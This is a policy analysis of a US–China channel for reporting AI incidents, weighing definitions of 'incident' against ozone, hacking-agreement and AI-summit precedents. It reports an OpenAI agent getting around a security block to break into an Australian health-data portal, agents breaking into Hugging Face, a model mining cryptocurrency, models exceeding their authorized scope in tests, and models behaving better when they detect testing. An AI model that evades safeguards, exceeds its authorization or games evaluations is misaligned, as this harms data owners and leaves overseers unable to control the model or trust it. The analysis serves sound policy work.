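Calls need some threshold because these events are common. Wang cites a British research center that recorded 306 cases of AI systems going out of control in July 2026. If each case led to a call, the duty officers would get about ten a day, most of them presumably minor, and would soon stop paying attention. But a threshold high enough to prevent this would screen out the small failures that give the earliest warning. The two governments could use the channel for emergencies and exchange a list of lesser events every few months. VOA's experts thought even a first exchange of information about recent incidents would make the November talks a success.

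An event in spring 2026 shows how much depends on the definition. An American intelligence analyst used a chatbot to study a cargo ship, and the chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying nuclear material. The US military was preparing to board the ship when an officer checked the report again. CCTV and Wang relay the story from CNN, and Wang adds that the ship was Chinese and that the false report described parts for nuclear weapons bound for Iran. The Pentagon declined to comment.

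No agent had broken into anything and nobody was hurt, so the event would not meet Triolo's or Chan's threshold. Yet it could have led to an armed confrontation at sea. Xinhua's English version of the Chinese announcement uses "AI-related incidents", which fits a chatbot's mistake somewhat better than "AI incidents" does. Even so, an American officer seems very unlikely to call Beijing to explain that he had nearly boarded a Chinese ship by mistake.

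Wang suggests that CNN's story prompted the agreement, because the New York talks began two days after the story appeared. The timing is weak evidence, because Rudd dates the agreement in principle to May and neither government has linked the story to the agreement.

### Eighty-four days in Australia

Before either government can warn the other, four things have to happen:

1. Somebody notices what the AI system has done.
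2. The company that runs the system tells its own government.
3. That government decides that the event is serious enough.
4. It tells the other government.

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent was collecting Australian medical data when a security measure blocked it. According to CCTV, the agent found a way around the block, got into a data portal of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, obtained internal files and tried to write to the server. Some press reports called this a Medicare portal, after Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI noticed the break-in only in August, during a review, and told the Australian government by email on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. It apologized publicly on 28 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called such incidents unacceptable.

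Australia isn't a party to the US–China arrangement, but the portal could as easily have belonged to a Chinese ministry. The channel would then have made little difference to most of the delay:

| Step | What happened in the Australian case | What a US–China channel would change |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | OpenAI noticed 44 to 74 days after the break-in | Nothing |
| Company report | OpenAI wrote to the Australian government 10 to 40 days later | Nothing, unless the law set a deadline |
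| Government threshold | The company wrote directly, so its own government did not have to decide | American officials would have to judge whether a health portal was important enough |
| Notice to the other side | The same email | The message could arrive within minutes |

OpenAI noticed at some point in August, so detection took at least 44 of the 84 days. A law requiring the company to report what it found within three days would have brought the news one to five weeks sooner, while the hotline would have sped up only the last step.

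The channel could be more useful in the other direction. If the Chinese ministry's own staff had noticed the intruder in June, a Chinese official could have called Washington and asked whether it was an American agent. American officials would have asked the companies to search their records. Hugging Face was in a similar position in July, when it noticed the break-in but had no quick way to ask whose system was responsible.

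### Whether companies have to report

Triolo says both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, implying that neither country has an adequate one yet.

Some partial duties to report incidents exist. A California law passed in 2025 gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to a state emergency office. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Deception also counts if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, this happens outside a test designed to provoke it, and it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Australian break-in would probably not qualify, since nobody was hurt. Even if an incident did qualify, a report to a state office in California would not automatically reach the officials who talk to Beijing.

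China's rules on cybersecurity incidents, which took effect in November 2025, set much shorter deadlines. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report a serious event, and most other network operators have four. But the rules mainly cover damage to an operator's own network. If a company's AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network, the hospital would have to report it, but the company might not have to and might not even know it had happened.

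Chinese guidance on AI comes closer to addressing the problem. According to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework names models that deceive evaluators or break out of test environments, and calls on developers to check safety during training. But the framework is not binding. The binding rules for generative AI apply only when a company offers a service to the public in mainland China, so a developer could have a serious escape during an internal test without breaking any of them.

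Analysts quoted in The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* doubted that the alert system would work well without the private sector. Even with an excellent connection, Bessent and He could have no information to share, because the people who know what the agents are doing work for OpenAI and Alibaba.

### Telling an accident from an attack

The researcher Christopher LaRoche supports the hotline, but he wrote in November that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

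Leaving the cause of an attack open helps an official make the first call quickly, but the person who answers will ask about the cause almost at once. The calling government would then say that it had not ordered the attack, whether its agent had escaped or it had in fact given the order.

The caller could hand over the account names and server addresses the agent was using, so that the victims could shut it out, or have the company stop the agent while the victims watched. Either step would be more useful than a denial, and although it wouldn't prove that the attack was an accident, a real attacker would be reluctant to take it. Both steps would also reveal how an American company runs its agents. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that how long it lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

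*US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, in The Straits Times, describes proposals for the military version of this problem that Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai published shortly before the September summit. Sisson would let only humans start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. She notes that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the country under attack might struggle to tell this from an attack the other government ordered. Jiang wants a dedicated military hotline because automated attacks and defenses could escalate too fast for people to intervene. He may be right that the existing channel is run by the wrong officials for that, since a finance minister and a vice-premier for trade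 are poorly placed to answer questions about an agent in a missile network.

### Liu Chong's three questions

Days after the summit, a Chinese researcher proposed that the two countries agree on what their words mean. Liu Chong directs a center for technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security. Newspim's *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국* (2026), a Korean report based on the South China Morning Post, sets out three matters on which he thinks Washington and Beijing need common criteria:

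- how much independent action by an AI system amounts to dangerous autonomy;
- which kinds of model behavior count as a security incident;
- when, as risk grows, developers should slow or stop training.

Few people would worry about a coding agent that chooses its own tools. An agent that looks for a way around a security block, as the one in Australia did, is more troubling, and one that then edits its logs is worse. If officials had agreed on a scale of autonomy with steps like these, a caller could convey a lot in one sentence without revealing how the model works.

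Answering the question about security incidents would supply the definition that the September texts lack. Officials would have to decide whether to count failed attempts and attempts made during tests.

It is surprising that Liu asked about training at all, because Chinese diplomats had spent September accusing Americans of fearmongering for suggesting a slowdown, and the minister of state security had just published an article on AI that did not mention rogue models. But according to AI Safety in China, CICIR had already warned of loss of control in a May essay, which cited Anthropic's Mythos model as a sign of how fast AI was advancing.

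Liu may also have been thinking of Chinese interests. Any rule about when to slow training would probably affect American companies first, because they have the most capable models, though common criteria would apply to Chinese companies as soon as they caught up. He wants American companies to take the lead in disclosing risks, since many of their best models are closed to outsiders, and he wants mature safety technology to become a public good. A suspicious American could read this as a request for free access to American research, although Liu says that neither country needs to share its core technology or its models' parameters.

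He would rather have a response that gets stronger as the risk grows than fixed red lines, because he thinks the technology changes too fast for anyone to draw them. Jiang, by contrast, wants explicit red lines around nuclear systems. The two positions are compatible, since a government can ban AI from launching missiles while it adjusts the rules for training. But a sliding scale gives a reluctant government more room to argue that it has not yet reached the next step.

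Some Americans had made a similar suggestion. Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two sides to establish a way to define urgent safety concerns.

### The glossaries

They could build on earlier work. Tsinghua CISS and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security since October 2019, and each has published three reports on terminology, according to Tsinghua CISS's *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026). *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) credits the talks with helping to prepare the official meeting in Geneva in 2024. It also mentions a 2026 Brookings report on a common understanding of the risks from non-state actors.

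Each side wrote its own reports, so a reader can see where American and Chinese experts understand a word differently, but not necessarily which meaning the two governments would use in an emergency. The glossaries resemble the September texts in this respect.

Jiang wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two countries cannot use the same words to justify different levels of machine autonomy. That is a good reason to define "incident" too. Without a shared definition, Washington might report every break-in by an AI agent while Beijing reported only those that caused a blackout, and each would accuse the other of bad faith though both had kept the promise as they understood it.

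Still, the Geneva meeting went badly after nearly five years of these talks. A glossary helps people who want to understand each other, but misunderstanding may not have been the problem in Geneva.

### The test cases

The September texts could cover all four test cases or hardly any, depending on how the governments define an incident. The table compares Triolo's and Chan's thresholds with a broader, invented one, under which an incident is any time an AI system exceeds its developer's limits, even in a test.

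| Event | An agent gains unauthorized access (Triolo) | Serious physical or economic harm (Chan) | A system exceeds its developer's limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign using Claude | Arguably, although people directed it | Possibly | Yes |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Yes | Doubtful | Yes |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | No | No | Yes |
| ROME | Probably not | No | Yes |

The espionage campaign shows how leaving the cause open can help. An American official could have raised it as an incident and asked for help without first accusing the Chinese state of sponsoring it. Beijing might still have denied any involvement, but it would have had less reason to refuse to talk.

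The break-in at Hugging Face would count under Triolo's threshold because the agents entered an American company's servers without permission. Chinese developers publish models on Hugging Face, so they would have wanted to know about it, though American officials might reply that what one American company's agents do to another does not concern Beijing. Washington could not have told the developers until OpenAI had worked out what its agents were doing, and by then the attack was over.

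The cases of GPT-6.1 Astra and ROME show what this wording leaves out. In ordinary speech, an incident is something that has happened to somebody. When a model exceeds its authorized scope in a test and its developer keeps it from release, most people would say there was no incident, even though the test may have revealed a tendency that later causes one. ROME did mine cryptocurrency, but inside Alibaba, and the public learned of it from a research paper. Liu's question about training addresses this gap, because a developer deciding when to slow down must look at signs that appear before any harm.

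Aviation has a better definition. Under the international rules on investigating air accidents, an incident includes any event short of an accident that "could affect" the safety of a flight, so two aircraft that pass too close together have had one even if nobody on board noticed. The United States and China both belong to the organization that wrote those rules. Their negotiators could adapt the definition:

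> An incident is any occasion during training, testing or use when an AI system goes beyond what its operators have authorized, or when they cannot stop it, whether or not it harms anyone.

This wording covers all four cases without naming a culprit or mentioning misalignment. It would still not cover the cargo ship, because the chatbot was doing an authorized job badly. The two militaries would therefore need a separate rule for near misses at sea.

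The definition would be harder to accept than the word alone, because each government would be sending its rival a record of its companies' failed tests. It could also penalize companies for testing thoroughly and reporting honestly, since they will have more to report than companies that barely look, and competitors and the press will compare the numbers. Airlines faced the same difficulty, and since 1976 American pilots have been able to report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate them. Washington and Beijing could begin by exchanging totals without company names, for example the number of agents that tried to get around a security block during testing in the past three months. A Chinese expert who received such a total would not know which models were involved or what methods they used, but could check whether Chinese models were doing the same.

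## Whether mild wording leads to stronger commitments or replaces them

Negotiators who leave "incident" undefined usually expect someone to define it later. Some weak agreements have later become strict, but governments have also signed weak texts and gone no further. The disagreement over mild wording is about what officials, companies and voters do after the signing, and earlier agreements offer some evidence.

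### The two arguments

Defenders of mild texts think an agreement that demands little gives officials a reason to keep meeting. The officials get to know their counterparts, and their experts begin to agree on facts. When a disaster or a discovery makes stronger rules attractive, the governments can add duties to a text they have already accepted, which is quicker than starting again.

Jake Sullivan takes roughly this view of the 2024 accord on AI and nuclear weapons. He told the Los Angeles Times that it showed "we could actually do something on AI" (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). A commentary from a center at Fudan University (2026) is also hopeful, crediting the Beijing summit of May 2026 with moving AI into a more pragmatic dialogue between the two countries. The computer scientist Stuart Russell defended the voluntary declaration that governments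 adopted in New Delhi in February 2026. "The most important thing is that there are any commitments at all," he said, and he urged countries to develop them into binding law (Free Malaysia Today, *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI*, 2026).

If the defenders are right, later texts should contain more duties, especially after an alarming event, and vague terms should become more precise.

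Critics expect a leader who signs a weak text to take credit for acting and then lose interest. They also expect journalists to move on, officials to answer any demand for more by pointing to what they have already signed, and companies to learn that a promise is enough. Amba Kak, who helps run the AI Now Institute, an American research group, called the New Delhi text "another round of generic voluntary promises". She thought its wide support, especially from the United States, showed that the AI industry approved of it. If the critics are right, we should see later texts repeat or weaken the first one, deadlines pass without comment, and the number of signatories rise as the content shrinks.

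Kak's inference from wide support is a little hasty, since nearly every country has now joined the agreement that phased out the main ozone-destroying chemicals. But political scientists have also questioned the defenders' theory. In *The Transformational Model of International Regime Design*, Downs, Danish and Barsoom (2000) doubted that environmental agreements with many members and lenient terms tend to deepen over time.

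Both sides of this debate may overstate how much the first text matters. Perhaps governments adopt strict rules once the harm is obvious and the remedy is affordable, whatever they signed earlier.

### Ozone: Vienna and Montreal

The most encouraging precedent for a weak text is the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which governments adopted in March 1985. Chemists had warned since 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The convention required governments to take "appropriate measures", cooperate on research and exchange information. An annex listed CFCs among the substances "thought to have the potential" to alter the ozone layer, but no country had to produce less of them.

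Negotiators had tried to agree on more. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted a ban on most spray-can uses, which several of them already had at home. The European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, and its factories could produce more without reaching the cap. So each side proposed the duty that would require the least change from it, as American and Chinese officials tend to do with AI. When the two sides failed to agree, negotiators passed a separate resolution to keep negotiating and aim for a protocol on CFCs in 1987.

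They met that date when 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It required industrialized countries to halve their consumption of five CFCs before the end of the century.

Much had changed in thirty months. In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third since the 1970s. In 1986 DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. After an environmental group sued, the US Environmental Protection Agency had to decide by 1987 whether to restrict CFCs further. American producers therefore faced limits at home that foreign competitors might escape, and began to support an international agreement.

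When governments agreed in Montreal to halve CFC use, scientists had not yet established the cause of the Antarctic ozone hole, which people often give most of the credit for the agreement. The aircraft measurements that pointed firmly to CFCs became public about two weeks later. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalls in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the negotiators left the hole out of their discussions because its cause was uncertain, although it kept ozone in the news. An American or Chinese official who wants proof that misalignment caused an incident before agreeing to any duty is therefore asking for more than the ozone negotiators had.

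The Vienna Convention also usually gets too much credit for the Montreal Protocol. Its legal duties cannot have pushed any country to sign the protocol, because the convention did not enter into force until September 1988, a year after the signing. The resolution to meet again by a set date, and the workshops and negotiating rounds that followed, probably helped more.

The Montreal Protocol then became stricter. Its members had to reassess their limits at least every four years from 1990, with advice from expert panels. A two-thirds majority could speed up the cuts for chemicals already on the list, and the decision bound countries that voted against it. Members could add new chemicals by amendment. In 1990 they agreed to end production of the main CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for industrialized countries forward to 1996.

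China joined the Montreal Protocol in 1991, four years after it was first signed, when members had agreed on a fund to help developing countries pay to replace ozone-depleting chemicals. Beijing may likewise accept stronger duties on AI if they come with practical help, which would fit Liu Chong's wish to make mature safety technology a public good. But American officials would find it harder to share AI safety tools than refrigerants, because some of those tools also make models more capable.

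### Hacking for profit: the Obama–Xi agreement

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or "knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets by hacking to help its own companies. The agreement did not cover ordinary espionage. That summer the Obama administration had disclosed that hackers, whom American officials believed to be Chinese, had taken the personnel records of more than 20 million people from a government agency. The agreement did not cover this kind of theft because the hackers wanted the records for intelligence work.

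In *Red Line Drawn* (2016), the American security company FireEye reported that the number of active break-ins by groups it believed to be Chinese fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016. The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents met, so their one-sentence promise can't explain all of it. FireEye listed other likely causes, including Xi's reorganization of the military, public exposure of Chinese hacking, and American pressure such as the indictment of five Chinese officers in May 2014. FireEye could also count only the intrusions it detected, so some of the apparent decline may mean that the hackers had become more careful.

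Another security company, CrowdStrike, reported in October 2015 that hackers linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into seven American technology and pharmaceutical companies in the three weeks after the agreement. The first attempt came the day after the agreement.

The improvement did not last. In October 2017 the Trump administration and Beijing said they would continue to carry out the agreement, but in November 2018 Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said China was well outside its terms. A month later the Justice Department indicted two Chinese men for a long hacking campaign against technology companies and the firms that manage their networks, which officials called a breach of the 2015 promise. Washington also blames China for later intrusions into American power and water systems, but these seem to have been preparations for a conflict, so the agreement would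 not have covered them.

In the weeks before the summit, the Obama administration was preparing sanctions on Chinese companies, and it did not impose them after Xi made his promise. To that extent, a weak text replaced a stronger measure, which gives critics of mild texts some support. But the threat of sanctions may also be why Xi was willing to promise anything at all, in which case the text recorded what pressure had already achieved.

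The promise spread to more governments without becoming stronger. The leaders of the Group of 20 repeated it in November 2015, and several American allies obtained similar promises from Beijing. None of these texts added a way to check compliance or extended the promise to other kinds of hacking.

The agreement also included a hotline and ministerial meetings twice a year. The ministers met three times before Obama left office. The Trump administration replaced these meetings with a new one, which took place once, in October 2017. Meetings that depend on ministers wanting to hold them can lapse without anyone cancelling them, and the 2026 AI dialogue is vulnerable in much the same way.

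### The summit texts after Bletchley

Early results from the AI summits supported the view that mild wording leads to stronger commitments. In 2023, China and the United States both accepted the Bletchley Declaration's sentence on control and alignment. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* credits that first summit with new AI safety institutes in the United States and Britain and an expert panel to report on the science.

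At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union wrote a much franker passage. They recognized that severe risks could come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They also wrote of preventing "misuse or misalignment", according to the texts reproduced in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). "Propensity" is useful because it covers what a model tends to do. The passage would cover the agents that broke into Hugging Face two years later. But when the ministers recognized their role in setting up frameworks to manage such risks, they mentioned only "commercially or publicly available" models. That wording would leave out the model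 responsible for most of that attack.

The United States signed the Seoul statement. China took part in the talks but did not sign, The Independent reported. The wording may have been one reason, since Chinese delegates in Geneva earlier that month had dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic. Another may have been that the hosts invited China to the ministers' meeting but not the leaders' session.

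The ministers in Seoul planned to identify thresholds, the levels at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented this as the first agreement to develop shared thresholds.

The next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, produced a final statement with no thresholds. The copy in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) calls for AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy" and welcomes the earlier summits' work on safety, but the only AI risk it specifies is to "information integrity". China signed the statement, but the United States refused, warning that regulation could hold back innovation.

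Companies did somewhat better than governments. At Seoul, 16 of them, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish risk thresholds by the Paris summit, and several, among them Meta and Microsoft, did so. This supports the defenders of mild wording a little, although each company could decide for itself what counted as too dangerous.

A year later in New Delhi, both governments signed again. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) uses the word "voluntary" ten times and does not contain "safety", "risk", "control" or "oversight". The signatories noted only that better understanding of "the potential security aspects remains important". The day before the text came out, Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, had said, "We totally reject global governance of AI", so he evidently did not consider the declaration a form of governance.

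The UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on civilian AI by consensus in 2024. The United States proposed the first, 78/265, in March, and China proposed the second, 78/311, in July. Each country co-sponsored the other's. The American text deals with safe and trustworthy AI, and mentions human oversight mainly as a way to review automated decisions about people. The Chinese text is about helping developing countries build up their own AI. Neither applies to military systems or mentions models that escape control.

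| Text | United States | China | Language on control or alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Issues of control "relating to alignment with human intent" |
| Resolution 78/265, March 2024 | Proposed | Co-sponsored | Human oversight of automated decisions |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | Endorsed | Did not sign | Evading oversight, deception, self-copying, misalignment |
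| Resolution 78/311, July 2024 | Co-sponsored | Proposed | None on loss of control |
| Paris, February 2025 | Did not sign | Endorsed | None |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed | None |

The language on control expanded once, at Seoul, and then almost disappeared. No text that both governments endorsed after Bletchley mentions misalignment. Over the same period, support grew from 28 countries at Bletchley to 91 countries and organizations for the New Delhi text, according to Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). This record fits the critics' predictions well, including their prediction of missed deadlines.

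It is less clear that their explanation is correct. If the Bletchley text had satisfied governments, officials would be expected to have cited it as a reason to do no more. Instead, governments seem to have turned to other topics because Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden and the hosts of the later summits had other priorities. Hindustan Times' *AI Summit in India concludes with 86 countries signing New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that New Delhi put access to computing power and training first, because many countries still lack both.

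Some of the institutions have outlasted the summit language. The expert panel that began at Bletchley still reports on loss of control, and the UN General Assembly has confirmed the 40 members of a separate scientific panel on AI. A future negotiator could use their findings even if no recent summit text mentions loss of control.

### Can AI follow the ozone path?

AI resembles CFCs in some encouraging ways. A few companies make the most advanced models, as a few made most CFCs, so governments would have few companies to supervise. The harm can also reach people in countries that did not cause it. But AI mostly lacks two things that helped in Montreal.

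Scientists could measure ozone from the ground, from balloons and from satellites, so a Soviet scientist could check an American figure without relying on data from DuPont. Governments could also add up the tons of CFCs each factory produced. Misalignment has no comparable unit of measurement, and although outsiders can sometimes count break-ins, as FireEye did, the clearest evidence about a model's tendencies is in its developer's logs and tests. Even then, the model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested.

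Even an honest count of incidents could mislead. Suppose that reported escapes double in a year while the number of agents in use quadruples. The risk from each agent has halved, but newspapers will report that escapes doubled. The count will also rise if companies search harder, even when nothing has got worse. Governments would need to know how many agents were running and how closely anyone was watching them before they could compare two years, let alone two countries.

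CFCs were easier to replace than frontier AI agents would be. A refrigerator with a new coolant kept food just as cold, DuPont could expect to sell the new coolant, and governments in 1987 did not expect CFCs to determine which country would be most powerful. A company that replaces a frontier agent with a weaker, more predictable program may lose business, and its government may think it has lost ground to a rival.

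Partial substitutes exist for some jobs. A bank can detect fraud with a narrow model that has no internet access, and an engineering team can require a person to approve each change an agent makes. Developers can also sell better monitoring, much as chemical companies sold new coolants. These options would make a duty to monitor AI or require human approval easier to accept than a limit on frontier development, which has no good substitute yet.

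Hacking is a middle case. Victims often discover an intrusion late or never. A government that stops stealing designs can buy technology, recruit engineers or pay for its own research, but it could also keep stealing more discreetly instead of stopping. The 2015 agreement gave both sides an incentive to hide violations, and a duty to report AI incidents could give them an incentive to hide those too.

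### What lets a weak text grow

| Feature | Ozone | 2015 hacking agreement | US–China AI arrangements of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A date for returning to the text | Protocol planned for 1987, then reviews at least every four years | Two ministerial meetings a year, with no review of the promise itself | One further exchange by November 2026, with no later dates announced |
| A technical body | Expert panels | None | None announced |
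| A definition that members can widen | A list of chemicals | Theft for commercial advantage only | "Incident", without a published definition |

The hacking agreement shows that regular meetings are not enough. The ministers had a schedule, but no independent experts gave them an agreed count of intrusions, so each side could give its own account of whether the promise was working. The Seoul ministers had a deadline but no rule for what would happen if they missed it.

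The September 2026 texts promised another exchange in November, and the two presidents met that month. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described plans for "a direct channel for reporting serious incidents", in the paraphrase of VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026), but did not say whether it was operating. The speech did not change the agreed texts. "Reporting" would be stronger than the "communication" in those texts, but "serious" could narrow what the two sides report.

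The Straits Times reports that, according to the Chinese account, both sides promised in Shenzhen to develop an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". This leaves one possible opening for stronger commitments, because the plan could include a date for reviewing the incident channel if anyone proposes one.

The lack of a technical body may be easier to fix. Paul Triolo told VOA that the channel would probably need dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. They could keep in touch when ministers were quarrelling about chips. Bessent has said he wants "a shared vision of common goals and common threats", according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. Technical staff could at least work out whether a misaligned model is one of those threats, which trade officials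 meeting for a few hours are unlikely to do.

An undefined term is harder to judge. The two governments can in principle count anything as an "incident", but they have not agreed who may propose an addition or how they would decide on it. The ozone negotiators started with a list, so everyone could see what it covered and what adding a chemical would involve. Washington and Beijing could start with something narrow, such as Triolo's threshold of unauthorized access by an agent, and agree when to consider the next entry.

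If Bessent's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) is right, the understandings on military AI have widened since Lima to cover "major military actions". But neither government has published that addition, so a successor could drop it without withdrawing a published text.

### How much growth to expect

The modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the present relationship allows, said Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, VOA reports. He still sees some value in talks for building confidence and understanding the risks. Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group thinks easy agreements can build mutual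 trust, but he was talking about farm trade, which he considers much simpler than AI, according to The Straits Times.

If they are right, a negotiator should ask for a small addition that makes later growth possible. She might propose this:

> By 30 June 2027, technical staff from both governments will compare how often AI systems exceeded their operators' authorization in the previous six months. They will then recommend whether to change the definition of an incident.

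This gives the two governments a date, a group of people and a way to widen the definition. It doesn't slow any developer or affect chip controls, so it should require little more from either government than the September texts did. The comparison would be crude at first, because the two countries would count differently. But the staff would discover those differences while comparing ordinary failures rather than in an emergency.

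Setting a date would not by itself make either government want stricter rules. The 1987 deadline helped because American, Canadian and Nordic negotiators already wanted limits on CFCs and had a proposal ready. Trump wants to leave superintelligence as it is, and Xi's negotiators have more urgent issues to settle over chips, so the staff might meet in June 2027 and recommend nothing except another meeting.
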